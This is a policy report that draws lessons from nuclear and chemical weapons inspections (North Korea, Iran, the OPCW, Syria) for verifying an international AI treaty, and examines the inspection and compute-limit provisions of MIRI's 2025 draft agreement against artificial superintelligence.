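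On February 9, 1993, IAEA head Hans Blix asked for a special inspection of the two sites. Safeguards agreements allow such inspections when the information from the state and from routine visits is not enough for the IAEA to do its job. The agency had never before demanded one at undeclared sites against a government's wishes. North Korea refused, objecting that the IAEA was relying on intelligence from North Korea's enemy, the United States.

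The dispute went to the Board of Governors, whose 35 member states decide most matters by majority vote, with no vetoes. American officials arranged for the Board to see the satellite photographs. On February 25 the Board gave North Korea one month to comply. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On April 1 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, with only China and Libya voting against.

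This followed the IAEA's statute, under which inspectors establish the facts, the Board decides whether they amount to non-compliance, and the Council decides what to do. The first two stages ended less than two months after Blix's request. On May 11 the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its agreement. China and Pakistan abstained. The resolution imposed no sanctions, and the inspectors never got into the two sites. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

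The inspectors could also have reconstructed the history from the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods. The rods contained evidence of how long they had been in the reactor, and so of whether North Korea had replaced an earlier load and taken the plutonium from it. In May and June 1994 North Korea unloaded the rods without letting the IAEA select and mark the ones it needed. This destroyed the record of where each rod had been, so the inspectors could no longer use them to reconstruct the history.

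### The seals of 2002

The United States then negotiated a settlement outside the Security Council. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant in exchange for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The agreement postponed the question of past production until much of the construction was complete. For eight years, IAEA inspectors lived at Yongbyon, where they monitored the freeze with seals and cameras and supervised the rods, which stayed in a storage pond.

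In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the fuel deliveries stopped soon after. On December 12 North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. When the IAEA did not, North Korean workers cut the seals and disabled the cameras over a few days from December 21. The government ordered the inspectors out, and the last two left on December 31.

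The monitoring had worked. The IAEA knew at once which buildings North Korea had reopened and that the rods were no longer under guard. It could also say roughly how much plutonium the rods contained, which most outside estimates put at 25 to 30 kilograms. There was still time to act, because North Korea said it needed until the end of June 2003 to process all the rods.

North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the NPT on January 10, 2003, and the Board reported it to the Security Council again on February 12. The Council discussed the case in April, expressed concern and did nothing further. China, which had a veto, opposed pressure, and the United States was occupied with Iraq. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. *Safeguards in 2025* still listed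 readiness to return among the IAEA's goals.

A seal gives other governments warning and perhaps some months to respond. In 2003 they had both the warning and the time, but they could not agree on what to do.

### The 2015 Iran deal

The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, over an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted for the sanctions, which later gave Iran a reason to negotiate.

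In July 2015 Iran concluded a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it in gas form. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, and the other parties agreed to lift most nuclear sanctions.

The deal let the IAEA use electronic seals that reported their condition to inspectors, and a new instrument that monitored enrichment continuously. Previously, inspectors had taken gas samples at the plants and waited, often for weeks, for laboratory results. The new monitor, mounted on the pipes, used a detector to count gamma rays from uranium-235, and pressure and temperature sensors to measure the total amount of uranium gas in the pipe. Dividing the first quantity by the second gave the enrichment level. Cameras also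 covered the workshops that made centrifuge rotors, so that inspectors could count the centrifuges before Iran installed them.

Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that by late 2017 about 2,000 seals were in place in Iran and inspectors were spending 3,000 working days a year there.

For suspicious places that Iran had not declared, the negotiators set a timetable:

| Stage | Time allowed | Total |
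|---|---|---|
| Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access or another way to settle the concern | 14 days from the request | 14 days |
| A commission of the deal's eight members decides what Iran must do, by at least five votes | 7 days | 21 days |
| Iran carries out the decision | 3 days | 24 days |

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five of the eight votes, so together they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics objected that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up. The deal's defenders replied that uranium is very hard to remove completely, and later inspections tended to support them. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at each of three undeclared places they visited in 2019 and 2020, many years after the suspected work there. Iran had refused access to two of the three for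 about seven months, although the Additional Protocol normally requires it within a day.

An AI treaty could borrow this timetable for digital evidence only if inspectors already held copies of the training logs outside the operator's control.

### How the IAEA lost track

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring measures. It also stopped following a rule requiring states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it.

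At first the cameras kept running, but Iran kept the recordings and promised to release them if the other parties revived the deal. In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran over the uranium particles, Iran removed 27 cameras and the enrichment monitor at Natanz, one of its main enrichment sites. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the IAEA would no longer be able to reconstruct the record. The parties did not revive the deal, and the IAEA never received the recordings.

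Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, so in early 2025 they had a good account of Iran's declared stock. But they did not know how many centrifuges Iran had built. A later visit cannot fully close that kind of gap, because inspectors can count only the machines they see and must rely on Iran's own records for the total.

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained the uranium particles. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. Israel had prepared its attack well before the vote. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) recounts that Iran nevertheless turned against the agency and accused its director general of partiality.

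By the end of June, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on September 9 on steps for resuming inspections, but Iran had taken none of those steps by mid-November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. When the Board pressed Iran on November 20 for information on the uranium, Iran declared the agreement over. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and verification stopped once more.

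### What the IAEA can still account for

The agency circulated its latest report on November 13, 2026. In the quarter it covered, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, from September 12 to 15, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The table combines the November report with figures from the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

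| Item | What the IAEA last knew | What it knows now |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | Inspected in September 2026 | Still under inspection |
| Uranium enriched up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg in June 2025 | Amount and location unverified |
| All enriched uranium | 9,874.9 kg in June 2025 | Amount and location unverified |
| Centrifuges | No access to the workshops since February 2021 | Number unknown |
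| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on June 12, 2025, never inspected | Exact location and contents unknown |

The 440.9-kilogram figure is unusually well founded for material that inspectors can no longer observe. They had verified 432.9 kilograms and estimated the remaining 8 from operating records. At 60 percent enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for one weapon, so the stock would be enough for ten if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms survived at one site, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026).

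Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, but such images cannot show what the vehicles carried. Diplomats believe the new enrichment plant is in the same tunnels. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit the plant on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing started.

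To restore continuity of knowledge, inspectors would have to find and measure the whole stock again. If they found only 400 kilograms of the most enriched uranium, Iran could say the rest was lost in the strikes that damaged its plants. Inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise, because material buried under rubble or scattered by an explosion is hard to weigh.

Iran blames its attackers for the loss of access. Its ambassador to the IAEA told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The four Western powers answered in November that Grossi saw no technical obstacle (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Damage cannot explain all of the lost access, because the strikes of June 2025 missed 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities, and Bushehr was the only one of these 13 that inspectors entered in the quarter before the June 2026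 report.

Iran's other objection is harder to dismiss. In November it told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also worried about how well the agency could protect confidential information, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. As in Iraq, what inspectors learn could also help someone choose bombing targets. Governments that declared their largest AI data centers to an inspectorate might have the same concern.

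### Sanctions that return without a vote

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal expected that a veto might one day protect Iran, so they devised a procedure known as snapback. Any remaining party to the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that decision.

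Britain, France and Germany started the process in late August 2025. On September 26 Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but only four of the Council's 15 members supported it, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). The sanctions returned the next day.

Reimposing sanctions did not ensure that governments would apply them. Russia and China maintain that the UN measures ended with the deal. Snapback protected the sanctions from a veto, but Russia and China could still veto the expert panel meant to check whether states complied. Before the sanctions came back, Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, noted that the two countries might block both the panel and the committee that were meant to oversee the sanctions. On September 17, 2026, they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate.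 Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that the proposal had received 11 votes.

Eight days before that veto, the IAEA's Board had reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The referral came almost 15 months after the finding of non-compliance because the Board had deferred it to a separate resolution. Iran's foreign ministry called the new resolution "fundamentally irrelevant", according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

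The Council met on October 27. Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, but diplomats expected little to follow because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic. By the Board's next meeting, in November, Iran still had not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council. If an AI treaty relied on the Council to punish violations, each could veto sanctions against itself.

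## The Chemical Weapons Convention: short-notice inspections and private industry

Most developers of large AI models are private companies that guard their methods from competitors and foreign governments. Chemical companies are in a similar position, and international inspectors have routinely visited them since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. The treaty bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It had 193 member states in December 2025, according to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

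The treaty's inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which employs about 100 inspectors. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of all declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes according to the Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*. Their main task now is to check that nobody is making new weapons, especially in civilian plants.

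Many industrial chemicals can also kill, so the treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and amounts that fit that use. Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so routine checks follow three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little use outside weapons, Schedule 2 those with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 those that industry uses in large quantities. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals are also open to inspection, because some could switch to making weapons.

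### A routine visit to a company

The OPCW chooses most industrial sites with software that weighs a plant's apparent risk and the date of its last inspection, so an inspection doesn't imply an accusation. Britain receives about ten inspections a year, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016). India received 22 in 2023, according to its National Authority CWC (2024). In the United States, rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) allow a combined total of at most 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals.

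| Type of plant | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Records checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | No limit | Three previous years and the current one |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | Three previous years and the current one |
| Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | Previous year and the current one |

In Britain, the government telephones the company as soon as the OPCW gives notice. Two to four inspectors usually arrive, and British officials check their passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. Two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down then stay with them for the whole visit.

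The visit opens with a briefing by the company, which may last up to three hours. The inspectors need it because they know little about the plant's manufacturing process, which the company does not have to declare. After a tour, they choose what to examine more closely. They may ask to see control rooms, disused buildings, warehouses and waste treatment areas. They may also ask to see the first-aid room, because the medicines there can suggest which chemicals the staff handle. They question plant and laboratory managers during the inspection.

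Inspectors then review the plant's records. For a scheduled chemical, they compare purchases, production, imports, consumption, sales, waste and losses, much as the IAEA does for uranium. They can ask for invoices, delivery notes and the company's accounting software. An AI inspectorate could similarly compare the chip-hours available at a site with the work its operator declared. Inspections only occasionally include chemical sampling, and plant staff usually collect the samples while inspectors watch. If the samples leave the site, at least two approved laboratories must test them.

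The inspectors produce preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing. The company can correct errors and point out sensitive information before the inspectors and the government sign them. Small discrepancies are common. A rarer and more serious result, an "uncertainty", means that the inspectors could not complete the balance or enter a building they needed to see. All member states then have reason to doubt the host's compliance. The company may also face prosecution, because the British law that implements the treaty makes it an offence to keep inadequate records or deny sufficient access. An AI treaty would need similar national laws, since it would bind governments and not companies.

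Companies also receive legal protection. The treaty's annex on confidential information has the same force as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Under British law, unauthorised disclosure of what inspectors learn is a crime. Before inspectors leave, officials check that they have erased their hard drives and are taking no papers without the plant's consent.

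The convention's interview rules are much weaker than those inspectors had in Iraq after 2002. The *General Rules of Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, let inspectors question any employee, but only with government representatives present. The representatives can object to a question as irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the government receives the question in writing and answers it itself. Such interviews can clear up a production figure, but an engineer is unlikely to reveal a secret programme in one.

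### From request to report

The treaty provides for challenge inspections when routine visits cannot settle a suspicion. Any member state may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The MIRI draft contains a version of this power.

The requesting state sends its case to the OPCW's director-general and to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all Council members (31 votes) decide to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may vote, according to the treaty text in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

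The remaining deadlines come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The OPCW names the site to the accused state | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after landing |
| The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after landing |
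| The team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after landing |
| The team gets access inside | 108 hours after landing |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to base |
| Draft final report goes to the accused state | 20 days after the inspection |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection |

Negotiating the perimeter at the site can take up to 72 of the 108 hours. Access is faster at most declared plants, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and get in after a briefing of at most three hours. At an undeclared site, five days can pass between the 12-hour notice and entry. That delay may be acceptable for chemicals, which leave traces in drains and soil, but a data center operator could overwrite its logs in far less time. Watching the gates would not help much either, because a model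 can be sent out over the network. The treaty also exempts staff from searches when they leave, so one of them could carry out a disk in a pocket.

Inside the perimeter, the team and the host negotiate managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or admit only one inspector to a sensitive room. It may let the team pick a number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. It may also limit a chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present, to protect the recipe of a legitimate product. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is irrelevant to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

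Some of these measures would defeat an AI inspection, because the inspectors would need to examine the computers that had been covered or logged off. Random selection and restricted analysis look more useful. Software could, for instance, check a job log against a FLOP limit and give the inspectors only the result, though they would have to trust both the software and the log.

The host may restrict access to protect national security, and may take into account its constitutional limits on searches. The treaty forbids using either to hide violations. Inspectors cannot overrule a host that does so, but they can describe the obstruction in their report. The Council then decides whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused the procedure. An accuser that did may have to pay part of the cost. The Conference of the States Parties, which includes all the treaty's members, can suspend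 a violator's rights and refer grave cases to the UN.

### Why no state has requested one

No state had ever requested a challenge inspection when the director-general reviewed the procedure in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), although states have made many accusations. Cuba, for example, accused the United States of violating the treaty at Guantánamo Bay but did not request an inspection there.

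Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes the procedure as a last resort that becomes harder to use the longer it goes unused. Its first use would attract intense attention, and an inconclusive result would damage its credibility. This is plausible for the 2010s but does not explain why no state used the procedure in its early years, before such expectations had built up.

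*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) attributes the disuse to great powers that protect violators. Syria, which Russia protected, fits this explanation. But Russia has no veto in the OPCW and would have needed 30 other votes to stop an inspection. Its protection mattered more for what would happen after inspectors found a violation. The explanation also does not cover countries without such a protector.

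The director-general says states found other ways to get what they wanted. They asked for special missions, including ones in Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. Britain and Ukraine invited inspectors onto their own territory, so the inspectors did not need access to the suspect's. FDD (2025), a US think tank, reports that two OPCW-approved laboratories tested samples from the Ukrainian front line, where it says Russia used riot control agents, which the treaty bans in war. The director-general's explanation fits attacks, whose victims can ask for help, better than secret production, since a state hiding a factory will not invite anyone to see it. In a case of suspected production, the accuser may hesitate because it has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source, and because the accused could demand an inspection in return.

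The threat of an inspection may also have deterred some violations, but there is no way to count them. Practical preparations remain incomplete. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not told the OPCW where a team could enter the country, and 107 had no radio frequencies on record for inspectors to use.

### Syria: samples from across the border

Greengarden (2019), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the United States and its allies missed an obvious opportunity to request a challenge inspection in April 2018. They bombed Syrian sites within a week of a chemical attack on the town of Douma instead of requesting one.

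Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. It declared a weapons programme, and by 2016 the OPCW had apparently verified its elimination. But attacks continued, and from 2014 the OPCW investigated them through a special fact-finding mission that Syria had accepted. In May 2014 a bomb hit the mission's convoy on its way to an attack site, and the mission did much of its later work outside Syria.

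When sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the inspectors judged a visit too dangerous. They went instead to neighbouring Turkey, where they attended autopsies, obtained samples from victims and interviewed survivors and medical staff. Other people had collected soil and dead animals at the site, so the inspectors could not vouch for how those samples had been handled before they received them. But because samples from the Syrian government, which denied responsibility, also contained sarin, it was hard to argue that one side had planted the evidence.

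A joint UN and OPCW team then tried to establish who was responsible. Laboratories compared impurities in the sarin with those in samples the OPCW had kept of a precursor chemical from Syria's declared stock. The impurities matched, and in October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government. An AI inspectorate might likewise keep protected records of declared training runs so that it could later trace an unexplained model.

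Inspectors reached the site in Douma two weeks after the attack. They took more than 100 samples there and elsewhere, interviewed witnesses and concluded in 2019 that someone had probably used chlorine. Two former inspectors disputed the conclusion, and Russia used their objections against the OPCW. Another team had been reviewing Syria's original declaration since 2014. It compared documents, questioned officials and tested equipment, and found gaps in the declaration. Syria repeatedly amended the declaration but never fully explained the gaps.

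The findings went to the UN Security Council and the OPCW's political bodies. The Security Council had created the joint team, but in late 2017 Russia vetoed the extension of its mandate, and the team closed. In the OPCW, where no state has a veto, members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Its new team attributed several attacks, including the one in Douma, to Syrian forces. In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to correct its declaration. Syria did not do so, and the Conference suspended its voting rights in April 2021. This penalty was mild, but it went further than anything the Security Council had agreed on.

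Inspectors gained much better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new government let them in, and they made four visits, according to Jusoor's *Russia Sabotages Chemical Weapons Inspections in Syria*. In March 2026, the Security Council heard that at least two places they had visited in 2025 might belong on Syria's declaration. Fighting in the region had halted further visits, but the inspectors were still interviewing people and reading documents (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026).

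### Who inspects under other treaties

The OPCW is unusual because states have more often inspected each other. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database at Uppsala University of arms control agreements since 1817. Participants in a two-day online workshop in April 2026 analysed the 99 provisions in the database that give someone a right to verify compliance. The table shows the shares published in *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, and the counts those shares imply.

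| Who inspects | 61 provisions in bilateral treaties | 38 provisions in multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| The states themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An international body | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

Of the 18 multilateral provisions that rely on an international body, 10 use one created by the treaty and 8 use an existing one. International bodies also carry out the inspections under 9 of the 13 provisions for challenge inspections. A neutral body is an advantage when a treaty has many members, since 100 states inspecting one another would form 4,950 pairs.

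Andersson Sundén and colleagues place the 99 provisions in 33 treaties, but Chennery and colleagues count 31. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, also worked with 31 agreements from the database. None of them explains the difference, so the correct number is unsettled. This does not affect the table, because its shares are calculated from provisions, not treaties.

The finding most directly relevant to AI is that international inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that send back data, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. The workshop participants conclude that an AI inspectorate should monitor continuously and use visits as a backup. However, the ratio is based on few cases. If 7 of the 21 provisions for international bodies included remote monitoring and 3 of the other 78 did, the ratio would be 8.7. Two more among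 the 78 would lower it to 5.2. The ratio also depends on what the bodies inspect. Cameras suit stored uranium, which is supposed to stay in place, while the OPCW's routine industry checks rely mainly on visits and records.

### Pay, tenure and speed

OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would compete for staff with the companies it inspects. Inspectors who left to join one of those companies would bring knowledge of its rivals.

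The OPCW limits most employees to seven years of service, which makes staffing harder. Its director-general complained in 2025 that the rule made it difficult to keep the right mix of specialists and pass on their knowledge. Member states let the organisation rehire former inspectors in November 2024, which he said had noticeably improved its work, and they allowed exceptions for other posts in March 2025.

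Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work. But the chemical treaty has sometimes been slow to adapt. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in England in March 2018, member states agreed to add that family of chemicals to Schedule 1. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Bertha points out that Novichoks were already illegal under the treaty's general definition, but until the change no state had to declare them. An AI treaty could combine a similarly broad ban with technical limits that its inspectorate can update without new negotiations.

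### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers so that inspections would not go unused, as the challenge inspection has. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and an anomaly in computing activity would start an inspection without any state having to accuse another. The OPCW's selection software is a partial precedent, but it chooses among declared sites for routine visits and does not respond to signs of cheating.

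The proposal does not say who would set the trigger. If negotiators wrote it into the treaty, it would soon be out of date, and operators could stay just below it. A political council could revise it but might also weaken it to protect a member. Technical staff could adjust it quickly and keep parts of it secret, but states would then have to accept inspections under a rule they could not fully examine. As a compromise, the council could approve the general method and a yearly limit on visits, while the staff set the exact values and outside auditors check that the staff treat all countries alike.

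False alarms could overwhelm the inspectors. If a network checked 1,000 data centers once a week and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would produce 520 false alarms a year. Sending four inspectors for a week to investigate each one would take 2,080 inspector-weeks. An inspectorate the size of the OPCW, with 100 inspectors who each spend 20 weeks a year in the field, has 2,000. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would reduce the burden to 208 inspector-weeks, but a less sensitive trigger would probably miss more real violations. The inspectorate could send written questions first and visit only if the answers were unsatisfactory. The chemical treaty gives states ten days to answer such questions, a delay that would put digital evidence at the same risk as the Iran deal's 24 days.

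Triggers also work best where inspectors already have data. A hidden site with smuggled chips and its own generator might not activate any of them, so states would still need the right to request an inspection based on their own intelligence. A government that would turn away inspectors after a formal accusation could also turn them away after an automatic trigger.

The evidence on whether states would agree is mixed. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found that signatories were no more likely to leave a treaty unratified when it had more verification provisions. But negotiators may have removed provisions that would have kept states from signing, and the sample excludes treaties that collapsed in negotiation. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, count 17 new agreements with independent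 verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. In Wan, Miars and colleagues' ranking, the treaties with the strictest verification are between Washington and Moscow, which had equal reason to demand it of each other.

Those treaties also offer a simpler way to avoid accusations. Under the START agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, each side could carry out a fixed number of inspections a year without giving a reason. An AI treaty could give its members or its inspectorate a similar quota, with part of it reserved for sites chosen at random. False alarms could not raise the number of visits above the quota, and a government that received inspectors would not have to explain an alarm to its public.

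## A draft AI treaty: the powers in MIRI's 2025 text

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), adapts many of these arms control rules to AI. Its 15 articles are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. No government has adopted the text, and they describe most of its numbers as guesses that need further study.

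The draft puts the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other states can join. The two countries form its Executive Council, which sets policy by consensus. Below the Council, a technical body keeps registers, proposes changes to the limits and coordinates inspections. National governments do much of the checking with their own inspectors and intelligence agencies, so the technical body would be less independent than the IAEA or the OPCW.

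### Permission to train

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report, no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The lower limit in the last row deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Inspectors cannot recall those files, but the draft would stop people from improving them much. Under the draft, inspectors count either the operations a chip performed or their equivalent in 16-bit numbers, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by changing the number format.

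Before a run in the middle band starts, the state must report the complete training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. The technical body's staff examine the data under supervision, and a log records what they open. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and they may not take data or storage devices away. Once training starts, the technical body can ask for checkpoints and the finished model, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

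Either government can withhold approval or demand changes, and the draft sets no deadline for an answer. A French company would need both governments' approval to train a model in France, even if the French government had no objection.

The approval work would add up quickly, because 10^22 FLOP is not much computation. Sixteen H100s can do it in about a week, for roughly $7,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. If the world's laboratories wanted to start 5,000 such runs a year, and each run occupied one American and one Chinese inspector for two days, the two governments would need 100 inspectors between them, each working 200 days a year, for the approvals alone.

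Developers would also have a reason to stay just under the reporting limit. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how a treaty might erode inside China, as companies and local officials persuade regulators to overlook small instances of under-reporting. Foreign inspectors on site would make this harder for reported runs, but no inspector would come to approve a run that a company declares as 9 × 10^21 FLOP.

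The draft's definitions also do not specify whether successive runs on the same model count as one. If each run counts separately, a developer with 1,000 H100s could split its training into a hundred runs of just under 2.8 hours and come close to 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days without reporting any of them. Adding one sentence that requires developers to sum the runs would prevent this.

### Registers, transfers and idle chips

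The hardware rules apply to any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI's *Summary* compares to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. A cluster also qualifies if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must find all such clusters, bring them into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and network connections. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips, but those with small clusters may have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely.

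States must announce any chip transfer 14 days ahead and wait for the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by saying that they had failed.

The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic given the timetable in MIRI's own appendix. Under that timetable, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have until the second year to register the smallest. Many states would therefore be in breach from day 121 despite acting in good faith. If inspectors started with hundreds of innocent violations, they would find it harder to pick out a deliberate one.

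Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory and cover the production of processors and memory, testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory that the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of them. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. MIRI points out that Taiwan never joined the NPT in its present status either, yet IAEA inspectors work there under a three-way agreement with the United States.

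In declared facilities, states accept continuous checks on chip use through inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, or devices on the chips. If the technical body cannot tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or approved equipment confirm that they stay off. This puts the burden of proof on the operator. By contrast, when the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges, it could report this but could not stop the machines.

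The same article allows less physical access to national security sites, such as military data centers, in exchange for more automatic monitoring. Governments would probably insist on this exception, but it also gives a government that wants to hide a training run a good reason to put it on a military base.

### One suspicion, step by step

The draft provides a series of responses when one state suspects another:

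| Step | Deadline | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| The accused state acknowledges the concern | 36 hours | Nobody else |
| The accused state explains itself | 5 days | Nobody else |
| The Council approves a challenge inspection | None | The United States and China |
| Inspectors enter the site | 24 hours after the Council's call | The accused state and the accuser, on the choice of inspectors |
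| The Council finds a violation and orders more monitoring, demands the surrender of chips or calls for sanctions | None | The United States and China |
| A state imposes its own sanctions or appeals to the UN Security Council | None | That state alone |
| A state takes "protective actions", which may include force | None | That state alone |

In a hypothetical case, China's new register lists 2,000 fewer H100s than the previous one. China says the missing chips broke, but the technical body never certified their destruction. American satellite images also show new cooling units on the roof of a disused textile mill that is not on the register.

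Washington sends its concern to Beijing, the Council and the head of the technical body at noon on a Monday. Beijing acknowledges it by midnight on Tuesday and replies by noon on Saturday that a flood ruined the chips, a contractor shredded them and the mill is now a cold store. The draft forbids states to destroy chips without oversight, so Beijing has admitted a violation, but a fairly minor one.

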